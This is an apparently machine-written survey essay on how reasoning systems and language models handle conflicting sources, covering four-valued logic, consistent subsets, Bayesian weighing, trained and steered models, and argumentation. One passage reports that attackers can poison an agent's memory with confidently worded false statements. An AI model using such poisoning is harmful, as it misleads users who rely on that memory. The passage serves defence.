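Surprisingly, the conjunction of B and N is F. Suppose informants disagree about *p* and nobody has mentioned *q*. Then "*p* and *q*" is not told true, because *q* isn't, but it is told false because some informants deny *p*. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which verifies this algebra in the proof-checking language Lean, describes this result as a pessimistic resolution of two incompatible kinds of ambiguity.

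### How the contradiction stays contained

An argument is valid in this logic if, under every assignment of values, its conclusion is told true whenever all its premises are. Explosion is invalid because, when *p* is B and *q* is N, its premises *p* and not-*p* are both told true but its conclusion *q* is not.

In Blasio's equivalent definition, the conclusion of a valid argument is always at least as high in the truth order as the conjunction of its premises. If every premise is T, their conjunction is T, so the conclusion must be T. Valid reasoning from undisputed premises therefore never reaches a disputed conclusion, which is what it means for the logic to confine a contradiction.

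Blasio is still dissatisfied because validity preserves only what is told true. "The library closes at 8" follows from the record even though the guide denies it there. Blasio discusses alternatives that give denials equal standing. One requires the conclusion to be told true whenever no premise is told false. This blocks the use of disputed premises, but a sentence that nobody has mentioned no longer follows from itself.

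### The library under four values

Passage A (the guide) gives a closing time of 5 and passage B (the web page) gives 8. Since the library has only one closing time, each passage also implies that the other's time is wrong.

| Sentence | Told true by | Told false by | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at 5 | guide | web page | both |
| The library closes at 8 | web page | guide | both |
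| The telephone number is the one on the web page | web page | no one | true |
| The library has a car park | no one | no one | neither |

A language model using this record could give the telephone number, report that the sources conflict about the hours, and state that it has no information about parking. But it would have no basis for choosing between the closing times, because the two sentences have the same truth value.

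Whoever fills in the record also has to notice that the two closing times are incompatible and then enter the denials. The guide never mentions 8, and this logic does not allow "it does not close at 8" to be inferred from "it closes at 5" and "either it does not close at 5 or it does not close at 8", for reasons given below.

The record also loses something on which the passages agree. Each implies that the library closes at 5 or at 8, and neither denies it. That sentence still gets the value B, because one passage denies the first half, the other denies the second, and the four values don't record which passage said what.

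Notice C, which says the web page is out of date, and notice D, which withdraws C, do not change the status of either closing time. Both times are already at the top of the information order, and adding a report cannot lower them. Belnap–Dunn logic is monotonic, so it cannot by itself represent a retraction or any other defeasible reasoning.

A source can also report that there is a conflict, as when a travel site mentions that the library's hours are disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that collects reports from several of Belnap's computers. If one reports "true" and another reports "both", four values are too few to keep the reports apart, so the server needs 2⁴ = 16, one for each combination of the four values it could receive. Web pages often summarise other pages, so retrieved documents could easily require all 16 values.

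### The loss of disjunctive syllogism

Disjunctive syllogism is the inference from "*p* or *q*" and not-*p* to *q*. People use it constantly. If the keys are in the coat or the bag, and they aren't in the coat, then they are in the bag. The inference is invalid in Belnap–Dunn logic. Let *p* be B and *q* be F. Then "*p* or *q*" and not-*p* are both B, so both premises are told true, but *q* is not.

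This inference is also the last step in the classical argument for explosion, so a logic that blocks explosion has to reject either it or an earlier step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Cologne School argued against explosion in the late fifteenth century by rejecting this inference. Rejecting it makes sense for disputed sentences, because if "*p* or *q*" is told true only because someone asserted *p*, a second person's denial of *p* gives no reason to believe *q*.

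The rule also fails where nobody disagrees, because validity takes every assignment into account, including those in which the whereabouts of the keys are disputed. A reader who learns that a film came out in 2019 or 2020, and that it did not come out in 2019, could not conclude that it came out in 2020. Reading documents often requires this kind of elimination, so giving it up everywhere to contain a few contradictions is a serious loss.

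One reply is to mark the sentences that are safe. Logics of formal inconsistency, developed by Walter Carnielli and colleagues, add an operator ∘, where ∘*p* means that *p* is consistent. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, describe it as controlling which contradictions the logic tolerates. On the four values, ∘*p* can mean that *p* is not B. If not-*p* is told true and ∘*p* holds, *p* must be exactly F, and "*p* or *q*" can then be told true only if *q* is, so elimination works again for every marked sentence. However, the marks have to come from outside the logic. If *p* is marked by mistake when both *p* and not-*p* are told true, everything follows, because no assignment satisfies *p*, not-*p* and ∘*p* together.

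*On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* describes a related six-valued logic, which adds a value above T for reliable positive information and one below F for reliable negative information. If *p* has the lowest value, "*p* or *q*" has the same value as *q*, so *q* can be inferred from "*p* or *q*" by elimination. Here too, someone must first judge which information is reliable.

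Another reply is to presume consistency until the input rules it out. Graham Priest's version uses only the values true, false and both. It considers the assignments that make every premise either true or both, and keeps those that minimize contradiction, meaning that no other such assignment gives the value "both" to a proper subset of the same sentences. Suppose the input contains the library's conflicting hours as well as the two premises about the film. Every assignment must make the hours contradictory, but "the film came out in 2019" doesn't have to be contradictory. The method therefore discards the assignments that make it so, and concludes that the film came out in 2020. If a document dating the film to 2019 is then added, that conclusion no longer follows, so the method is non-monotonic. On consistent input it gives every classical conclusion.

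Neither reply helps to choose a closing time. The operator can only mark the hours as disputed, and the least contradictory assignments all give both times the value "both" (true and false). The presumption of consistency also fails to resolve the three incompatible reports about where the minister was on Monday. Each of the least contradictory assignments gives one report the value "both" and makes the other two simply true. Every report is therefore at least true in all of these assignments, so the reasoner accepts all three, knowing only that at least one is in dispute.

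### Reasoning from the consistent parts

In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a different way to contain inconsistency. They kept classical logic but applied it only to maximal consistent subsets of the input. Such a subset is a consistent set of input sentences that would become inconsistent if any other input sentence were added. If the reader takes it as given that the library has one closing time, passages A and B yield two such subsets. Both contain the telephone number, but one gives the closing time as 5 and the other as 8.

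A strong consequence follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a weak consequence follows from at least one. The telephone number is a strong consequence. So is "the library closes at 5 or at 8", which preserves the agreement that Belnap's values lose. Each closing time alone is only a weak consequence, and "it closes at 5 and it closes at 8" is neither, because no subset contains both. Disjunctive syllogism still works within each subset, because the reasoning there is classical.

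Theorists of belief revision use the same subsets to consolidate an inconsistent belief base, but the agent keeps only the sentences that the selected subsets share. With passages A and B, this loses "5 or 8" because neither passage contains that sentence. Rescher and Manor delete nothing and look for shared conclusions instead of shared sentences.

The method's results depend on how the text is divided into sentences. If the web page's hours and telephone number form a single sentence, the guide's subset excludes the whole sentence, and the number is no longer a strong consequence. Belnap's logic avoids this because asserting "*p* and *q*" makes each part told true separately. The number of subsets can also grow quickly. Twenty unrelated two-sided disputes produce 2²⁰ subsets, just over a million.

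### A Belnap computer built on a language model

Assigning one of Belnap's values to a sentence requires separate evidence for and against it. Fitting, in *Negation As Refutation*, supplemented logic programming's usual mechanism for proving statements with one for refuting them. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), which extends a 2025 conference paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues get both kinds of evidence from a language model and call the result a Belnap computer.

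The system works on atomic statements, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". It asks the model to verify each statement and, in a separate prompt, to refute it. It asks each question three times and permanently stores the pair of majority answers, so that the statement's value can't change during a proof. A paraconsistent reasoner then works with the stored pairs. In one example, the model can neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether earlier inhabitants and Norse explorers count.

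The reasoner uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, a relative of Belnap–Dunn logic. Each answer can also be "undefined", when the model's output contains neither of the expected phrases. A compound is undefined if any part of it is, so "*p* or *q*" no longer follows from *p*, and the argument for explosion fails at its first inference as well as its last.

Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner remains sound and complete with a language model inside it. Soundness means that if the reasoner can derive a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion is verified under every possible set of stored answers that makes all the premises verified. Completeness means that the reasoner can derive every conclusion that meets this condition. The proof is short because any set of answers from a model is one of the assignments the logic already allowed, and a store can hold any such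 assignment.

The same proof would therefore work for a model that answered at random. Allen and colleagues state that the theorems concern how the reasoner treats the answers, not how good the answers are. The theorems also assume that the system puts each formula into words faithfully. They apply to the proof system on paper, not to the program itself, for which Allen and colleagues rely on 311 tests and code review.

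### How good the answers were

To measure the quality of the answers, Allen and colleagues built two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. One set came from GPQA, which contains expert-written science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three smaller models from the same families judged the pairs in May 2025. Each model used three styles of prompt. For comparison, the models also answered a single question about each pair, whether the answer was true or false.

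The two-question method gives a verdict only when the model can either verify or refute an answer, but not both. Otherwise it abstains. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers.

| Test set and judges | One question | Two questions | Pairs that received a verdict from two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
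| GPQA, smaller models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 49.9% |

The average gain is 0.062, but the two columns of scores cover different pairs. The single-question score covers practically every pair, while the two-question score leaves out the 40–50% on which the method abstained, which were probably harder. If F1 is a rough guide to accuracy, the larger models' wrong verdicts on GPQA fell from about 37% of all pairs to 18%, and their right verdicts from about 63% to 41%. That could be a worthwhile trade-off in medicine. A fairer comparison would let the single-question judge abstain too, for instance when its confidence is low. Allen and colleagues argue that models' confidence scores are unreliable, but they don't test a baseline that can abstain in this way. Asking two questions also used about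 twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took nearly three times as long.

The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the pairs. Allen and colleagues interpret this as genuine inconsistency in the models' knowledge, which no rewording of the statement could resolve. Their detailed results suggest that much of it comes from the prompts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o gave contradictory answers to 5.8% of pairs with prompts for a verdict alone, and to 56.0% with prompts for step-by-step analysis. The longer refutation prompt includes an instruction to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", and the longer verification prompt includes one to look for supporting evidence. A capable model can argue either side on request, so contradictory answers may often reflect only these instructions.

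Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache tried a looser version of the idea, asking four GPT models to score a statement's truth, indeterminacy and falsity independently from 0 to 1. In 66 of 100 responses the scores added up to more than 1, which they take as a sign of conflict that probabilities cannot express. Three random scores would add up to more than 1 five times in six, not half the time as they state, so the models did this less often than chance.

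Allen and colleagues also ran the whole system on a small medical database with 28 general rules and 200 facts about drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as one that classified every benzodiazepine as non-addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o then tried to verify and refute each one. The system found 92 contradictions between the database and the model, including one for each of the 25 opioids wrongly classified as non-addictive, and continued reasoning despite them. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

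For Valium, the record holds both the rule's conclusion that the drug is non-addictive and the model's refutation. The logic treats them alike, though a pharmacist would know which to believe. The demonstration also doesn't isolate what the logic contributes. A simple program that applied the 28 rules and asked GPT-4o about each result could have found the same disagreements without explosion, because it would never use the inferences that cause it. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning for future work.

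## Weighing sources by reliability, by calculation or by training

People who favour weighing evidence start by asking where each report came from, as a pharmacist would with two conflicting records about Valium. If two reports conflict, at least one source has made a mistake, so they estimate how likely each source is to be wrong. This gives a degree of confidence in each answer instead of a set of accepted claims.

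### The library as a calculation

Suppose the library closes at either 5 or 8, and the two times are equally likely before anyone reads anything. The printed guide (passage A) is right 80% of the time and the web page (passage B) 60%, and their errors are independent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then works as follows:

1. The prior odds of 5 against 8 are 1 to 1.
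2. The guide gives 5. It would do so with probability 0.8 if 5 were true and 0.2 if 8 were true, so the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
3. The page gives 8. It would do so with probability 0.4 if 5 were true and 0.6 if 8 were true, so the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.
4. The final odds are 8 to 3, so the probability of 5 is 8/11, or about 0.73.

Further sources add further factors, and the order of the factors makes no difference.

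| Evidence | Probability of closing at 5 |
|---|---|
| Guide alone | 0.80 |
| Guide and web page | 0.73 |
| Guide and four copies of the page, treated as independent | 0.44 |
| Guide and four copies, recognised as copies | 0.73 |
| Guide and ten independent pages | 0.06 |

When ten independent pages contradicted the guide, Dung's semantics left the matter undecided, but the calculation clearly favours 8. The probabilities of the two times also add up to 1, so a system can't be confident in both, as it could with a gradual semantics.

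The best argument for weighing sources by reliability is that, if the reliabilities are right, no other rule makes better forecasts on average from the same information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows that if the correct probability is *b* and a system reports *q*, its expected squared error is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by reporting a probability other than *b*. If the correct probability of the answer 5 is 0.73, reporting an even chance adds about 0.05 to the error, and asserting 5 with certainty adds about 0.07.

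A probability also helps people decide what to do. Horty thought the threshold for drawing a conclusion should depend on the harm of being wrong, and here people can calculate it. A visit at 6 o'clock has a 27% chance of success, so it makes sense only if the benefit of finding the library open is more than 2.7 times the harm of a wasted trip.

The two notices change how much the page counts. Suppose an out-of-date page is no better than a coin toss. If notice C is certainly right, the page's factor becomes 1 and the probability of 5 returns to 0.80. If notice D is genuine and withdraws C, the probability falls back to 0.73. If there is an even chance that D is forged, the probability is about 0.77. In an attack graph, by contrast, D either defeats C or does not.

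### Copies and near-copies

The 0.44 in the table would be correct if four people had each checked the closing time separately. If the second, third and fourth pages are copies of the first, they would give 8 whenever it did, whatever the true time, so each has a factor of 1.

Most real dependence lies between these extremes. Two websites might draw on the same press release, but a writer for one might also phone the library. Shao and colleagues calculated how much evidence such reports provide when each is 65% reliable. They measured dependence as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at a correlation of 1. The common advice to count each source once is therefore exact only for full copies.

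They also gave language models six reports from two sources, along with the reliability and the correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Telling them to count each source once made them worse when the reports were independent, raising their mean squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044. The same instruction reduced this distance by 0.014 for a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna. The strong models can therefore do the arithmetic when they are given the reliability and correlation, but retrieved web pages rarely supply these numbers. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three messages from AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may contain much less than three messages' worth of information.

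Sometimes the data show that one source copied another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, look for shared mistakes, because independent sources that are wrong will often give different wrong answers. Take two sources that are each right 60% of the time, on questions with five equally likely wrong answers. If they are independent, they give the same wrong answer 3.2% of the time. If one copies 80% of its entries from the other, this rises to 32.6%. Copying therefore makes a shared error about ten times as likely, but a shared correct answer only about one and a half times as likely. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this approach fails when the copied source is a good one and there are few errors to share.

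### Where the reliabilities come from

Dong and colleagues estimate reliability from the same data. A source is reliable if most of its claims are true, but judging which claims are true requires knowing which sources are reliable. Their algorithm starts by assuming that all sources are equally accurate. It then estimates which answers are true, uses those estimates to update the sources' accuracies and the probabilities that sources copied from one another, and repeats these two steps.

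They tested it on listings from 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who wrote a book, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting found the right authors for 71% of these books. Accounting for each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, accounting for copying between stores raised it to 83%, and accounting for both raised it to 87%. The stores that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among the ten most copied got only 58% right.

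The method needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Four passages about one library give it almost nothing to work with, so the reliabilities must come from elsewhere:

- Published ratings exist for some sites. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, use a composite of several ratings for 132 news sites, but nobody rates local library guides.
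- A developer can assign a score to each type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a document's relevance to the question by such a score. This works only if the label showing the type is honest.
- Users can report whether answers were correct. The system in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) uses this feedback to raise or lower each source's score, but a new source has no record.
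- A model can judge reliability from wording, such as "I think" or "definitely".

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested the last option in a memory system for AI agents. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, Bayesian updating with reliabilities inferred from wording scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping whichever statement came last. Bayesian updating had no advantage on a sample of ordinary conversations, which rarely contain unreliable contradictions. Inferring reliability from wording also lets attackers gain trust by writing confidently, and one such false statement received a reliability of 0.96. Singh's remedy scores a statement's wording and origin separately and uses the lower score. With this remedy, a flood of false statements that always fooled simpler systems had a 0% success rate. The remedy also requires tracking a claim's origin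 as it passes through trusted intermediaries, which Singh describes but did not build.

### Reliabilities compared with attacks

Declaring an attack takes less information than the calculation does. To declare that notice C attacks the web page, someone only has to see that the notice is about the page. The calculation also requires the probability that the notice is right and the accuracy of out-of-date pages.

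The exact reliability figures sometimes matter little. With one guide and one page, 5 comes out ahead whenever the guide is more reliable, and ASPIC+ gives the same result when a user ranks the guide above the page. But with four independent pages against the guide, 5 loses with a probability of 0.44 if the guide is right 80% of the time, and wins with a probability of 0.53 if the guide is right 85% of the time. Nobody could measure a single printed guide's reliability precisely enough to tell 80% from 85%.

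The answer also depends on how many closing times are possible. In Dong and colleagues' formula, a source of accuracy *A* contributes a factor of *nA*/(1 − *A*) to the answer it gives, where *n* is the number of equally likely wrong answers. The library calculation uses *n* = 1. With *n* = 5, two independent 60% pages outweigh the guide and reduce the probability that the library closes at 5 to about 0.25, because the pages would be unlikely to give the same wrong time by chance.

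A defender of weighing can reply that attacks and preferences rest on the same assumptions but leave them unstated. If a user ranks the guide above each page, ASPIC+ accepts 5 against ten independent pages. In the two-time calculation, that verdict is justified only if the guide is right more than 98% of the time. Few people would claim that of a library leaflet, and stating the number makes the problem obvious. The reply is convincing for preferences between sources. It is less convincing for notice C, because a single reliability score would hide the specific reason C gives for disregarding the page.

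### Training a model to weigh evidence

Developers can also train a model on examples of good weighing instead of applying a formula when it answers. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on sets of reports for which they knew the exact Bayesian answer. The training penalised a model for changing its confidence when a report only relayed an earlier one, and for changing it by the wrong amount when a report contained a new observation.

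Models that had learned only from the correct probabilities drifted by about one unit of log-odds after eight relays, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. The extra penalties cut this drift by 89–91% and the error in responding to new evidence by 41–44%. The models also became much better at distinguishing copies from new observations, so they had not just stopped updating. But every prompt stated which report came from which, and Huang and colleagues leave discovering these links as a separate problem.

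Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, work with ordinary retrieved documents, in a study first posted in December 2025. They trained four open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to write out their reasoning in a fixed form:

1. Judge whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and note its key fact and the quality of its source.
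2. Classify the documents as showing no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
3. Write an answer with citations, or refuse because the evidence is insufficient.

On 736 new examples, the training made the models much better at deciding whether to answer or refuse. The measure was F1 for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were warranted with the share of warranted refusals that the model made. No untrained model scored above 0.429 with the study's three standard prompts, and every trained one scored at least 0.826. Two of the models were also trained on the answers alone, without the written reasoning, and did worse on every measure under the shortest prompt.

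However, the training did not consistently help models adopt the correct answer when there was only one. They improved in 7 of 12 comparisons, which could easily be chance. In the refusal cases, the documents could not support an answer, whereas the guide and the web page each support one. The models therefore learned to recognise missing evidence, but there is little sign that they got better at choosing between conflicting sources.

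The second step is hard even for newer models. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five categories to 406 search queries. Eleven specialised classifiers chose the right category for 50–67% of the queries, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 70%. Removing publication dates made no significant difference, so the systems seem to recognise outdated pages from their content. When Khatri and colleagues planted a false answer in one of several agreeing pages, Gemini labelled the result as misinformation only 52% of the time.

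### Steering between context and memory

Steering changes a model's behaviour without further training. In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, showed that a single adjustment can shift a model between the text in front of it and what it learned in training. They worked with four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

1. They asked each question alone, then again after a passage that gave a false answer.
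2. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each prompt. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction.
3. They picked the layer of the network where the two averages pointed in the most different directions.
4. While the model processed a new question, they added a multiple of the direction at that layer. A positive multiple favours memory and a negative one favours the passage.

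As a control, they computed directions the same way from passages that agreed with the model's answer and from irrelevant passages, neither of which creates a conflict. The table shows how often the model gave the answer from memory.

| Test set | No steering | Direction from agreeing passages | From irrelevant passages | From conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
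| MacNoise | 46.2% | 67.1% | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| MemoTrap | 67.1% | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.1% |
| CounterFact | 36.0% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 54.4% |

On ParaConflict, the controls produced about four-fifths of the full effect. Much of the direction therefore seems to concern whether to use a passage at all, and only part of it is specific to conflict. The conflict-specific part mattered more for steering towards the passage, which raised passage-based answers on ParaConflict from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the controls reached only 84.4% and 83.2%.

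When there was no conflict, steering reduced accuracy on questions that the model had answered perfectly. Accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% with steering towards memory, and to between 86% and 92% with steering towards context. The effect of a direction learned on one test set varied when it was applied to others. It raised the share of memory-based answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact.

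These figures measure how well steering controls the model, not how well the model judges which source is right. Lou and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so steering it towards memory always steered it towards the truth. On RGB, a test with deliberately false documents, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82%, but the test counts the false answer as correct. Someone still has to decide which way to steer for each question. Steering between memory and context also can't settle the library's closing time, because all four passages are in the context.

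### Accuracy without reasons

Critics of learned weighing object that it offers no guarantee and no reasoning that anyone can inspect. Reordering the library passages can't change a Bayesian result or the verdict on a fixed attack graph, but it may change a trained model's answer. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its classification for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they repeated the request unchanged.

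Written reasoning partly addresses the objection, because a program can check each step that Mishra and colleagues' models write. Giving these models correct notes on the documents improved their citations in every comparison, which suggests that the answers depend on the notes. But telling them the correct type of conflict raised the share of appropriate responses by only about one percentage point, so checking the conflict label may reveal little about why a model answered as it did.

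Supporters reply that users need accurate answers, and that a guarantee about the step from graph to verdict is of little use if the graph is wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans who use language models, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source and should keep a correct answer when given a false claim. Most also said they would trust a model less if it failed to do so, and current models often fail. The survey did not ask whether they would give up explanations to get more accurate answers.

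The reply is strongest where someone can keep checking answers against the truth, as a bookseller can check authors' names against a book's cover. It is weaker against an attacker, who can look for cases that the tests missed. An operator who finds that Singh's system gave a planted statement a reliability of 0.96 can lower the number, but a trained model may make the same mistake and have no single number to correct.

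## Where the four approaches give different answers

Given the same library passages, the four approaches can lead to an answer of 5, 8 or neither. In the table, belief revision takes the passages in order from A to D. The probabilities assume that the guide is right 80% of the time and the web page 60%, and that both notices are genuine.

| Approach | Guide and web page | Notice C added | Notice D added |
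|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation, grounded extension | undecided | 5 | undecided |
| Argumentation, preferred extensions | 5 in one, 8 in the other | 5 | 5 in one, 8 in the other |
| Belief revision (AGM) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Belnap's four-valued logic | both times disputed | both times disputed | both times disputed |
| Weighing by reliability | 5, probability 0.73 | 5, probability 0.80 | 5, probability 0.73 |

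### Order, repetition and withdrawal

Belief revision gives 8 only because the web page arrived after the guide, while the other approaches give the same result in any order. Ignoring order suits retrieved documents, but in a conversation order carries information. Someone who says "5" and then "sorry, 8" is making a correction, and argumentation can account for this only if whoever draws the graph decides that the later statement attacks the earlier one and not the reverse. People don't always think a later date justifies a one-way attack. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, asked students to draw the attacks between short texts. When the only reason to make an attack one-way was the newer date of a cited publication, the students tended to draw it as mutual.

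Repetition has no effect in most of these theories. An AGM agent who hears a sentence it already believes changes nothing, and Belnap's record shows only whether at least one informant has asserted a sentence. Vesic (2014), in *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, points out that counting voters requires a multiset, which can contain the same item more than once, whereas most of this theory uses sets. Another way to count is to choose the consistent subsets with the most members. If the record holds eleven separate claims, one that the guide is accurate and one for each of ten web pages that give 8, this rule selects the ten pages. But this is a majority vote, so ten copies of one mistake count as much as ten independent reports. Only weighing the sources can count the independent pages and discount the copies, and only if someone knows which are which.

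The approaches also differ in how a system handles an unresolved conflict. Under grounded semantics it withholds an answer, under preferred semantics or four-valued logic it reports both sides, under AGM it chooses one, and with a probability it leaves the choice to the user. The system could turn probabilities into accepted claims by setting a threshold. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* considers a threshold of 0.55 and warns that the accepted conclusions can be inconsistent. For example, if exactly one of the three reports about the minister is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a probability of 2/3 and all three pass, although they cannot all be true. A threshold can also exclude an argument that the accepted arguments defend, which violates reinstatement. A probability is more useful than an extension for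 a single decision, such as whether to visit at 6, but an extension is safer for a list of claims that another program will reason from, provided the system meets the rationality postulates.

When a source withdraws an objection, Dung's semantics and truth maintenance systems fully restore the earlier position, while the Bayesian calculation restores it only to the extent that the withdrawal is likely to be genuine. The verdicts of AGM and four-valued logic stay the same, because notice C never changed them.

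### Proved connections between the theories

Despite these differences, some versions of the theories provably coincide. The best-known result connects argumentation to Rescher and Manor's maximal consistent subsets, the largest parts of the input that contain no contradiction. It concerns arguments built from a finite set of sentences in classical logic. An argument is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a consistent set of premises that entails the conclusion α and no smaller part of Φ does. One argument attacks another by "direct undercut" if its conclusion is equivalent to the negation of one of the other's premises. (ASPIC+ calls this kind of attack undermining.)

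As Vesic reports, Cayrol proved in 1995 that the stable extensions then match the maximal consistent subsets one to one. Each extension consists of all the arguments whose premises come from one subset. To see why a maximal consistent subset *S* yields a stable extension, take all the arguments built from *S*:

1. None of them attacks another, because *S* would then have to entail the negation of one of its own members.
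2. Any other argument uses some premise φ outside *S*. Since *S* cannot be enlarged and stay consistent, *S* entails ¬φ.
3. Some smallest part of *S* therefore gives an argument for ¬φ, which attacks the outside argument.

Conversely, the premises used in a stable extension must be consistent. Suppose some of them formed a smallest inconsistent set. If φ is one member of that set, the others form an argument for ¬φ. This argument attacks the extension, so it lies outside it, and the extension must contain an argument that negates one of the attacker's premises. But some argument in the extension also uses that premise, so the extension would attack itself. This half of the proof uses only admissibility, so the match also holds for preferred extensions.

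For the library passages A and B, stable semantics, preferred semantics, and Rescher and Manor's method all give the same two positions, one with 5 and one with 8. But this agreement depends on several conditions.

Whether extensions match the maximal consistent subsets depends partly on the choice of semantics. The grounded extension cannot match them when there are several, because there is only one grounded extension. Complete semantics can produce too many extensions. For example, φ, ¬φ and ψ have two maximal consistent subsets, {φ, ψ} and {¬φ, ψ}, but accepting ψ alone and leaving φ undecided is also a complete extension.

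Some attacks must also be one-way. An attack joins two arguments, but a contradiction can require three, as in the minister example. No two of the reports conflict, so the three arguments that only repeat them do not attack one another. If every attack were mutual, any conflict-free set would defend itself, and all three reports could belong to one preferred extension. Direct undercut avoids this because the first two reports together attack the third, which can be defended only by attacking one of them. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) also considers collective attacks, in which several arguments attack jointly, and these can represent a three-way conflict directly.

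The condition that matters most for language models is that the graph must contain every argument that the premises allow. Vesic gives an example of what happens otherwise, which carries over to the library. Suppose someone writes down only two arguments:

- The guide says the library closes at 5, and if it closes at 5 it is shut at 6, so it is shut at 6.
- The web page says it does not close at 5.

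The web page's argument attacks a premise of the guide's argument, which does not attack back because its conclusion is about 6 o'clock. The only extension therefore contains the web page's argument. Adding the guide's bare claim, "it closes at 5", as a separate argument restores the tie. A model that extracts arguments from prose will nearly always leave some out, so its graph can produce a definite answer even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

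The match also holds for ranked premises. In Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories, a reasoner takes a maximal consistent set of the highest-ranked sentences, then adds as many sentences from each lower rank in turn as consistency allows. Vesic reports that these subtheories correspond to stable extensions if attacks are direct undercuts and arguments are compared by the weakest-link principle. Modgil and Prakken prove a similar correspondence for a version of ASPIC+ that uses classical logic. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024) restates a 1992 system that is much the same as Brewka's but was developed independently.

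Critics have used Cayrol's theorem against argumentation, since anyone could compute the maximal consistent subsets directly without building the graph. Vesic replies that the arguments still explain why a conclusion is accepted, and that a program may need to build only the part of the graph relevant to the question. Vesic and van der Torre also found many systems that satisfy the basic postulates but do not correspond to maximal consistent subsets. The criticism seems fair for the verdicts in the cases the theorem covers. It does not apply to notices C and D, because a classical contradiction between sentences cannot express "this page is out of date" unless someone adds a premise linking whether a page is current to whether its contents are true.

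The theorem applies directly to belief revision, because consolidating an inconsistent belief base uses the same maximal consistent subsets that form the premises of the stable extensions. To revise a base by *p*, a program can add *p*, discard the stable extensions that do not use it, and keep the premises that all the remaining extensions share. This procedure defines one revision operator, and selecting only some of the remaining extensions before taking their shared premises defines others. The construction assumes a finite belief base in classical logic and a *p* that does not contradict itself.

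AGM's supplementary postulates imply that if learning *p* leads an agent to believe *q*, then learning "*p* and *q*" has the same effect as learning *p*. ASPIC+ with defeasible rules does not guarantee this, because adding an accepted conclusion to the premises can remove other conclusions. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the step of accepting arguments, since they prove that argument construction alone satisfies the corresponding conditions.

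Researchers have also applied ideas from revision to the frameworks themselves. Arieli, Borg and colleagues (2021) survey logical methods for argumentation dynamics, the study of how frameworks change. Suppose someone with all four library passages learns for certain that the library closes at 8, and wants to change the graph as little as possible so that the web page is accepted. They could either delete the guide's attack on the page or add an argument that the guide contains a misprint. Both are single small changes, and the principle of minimal change does not determine which to make, just as it did not determine which belief to give up in the example of Pedro's birthplace.

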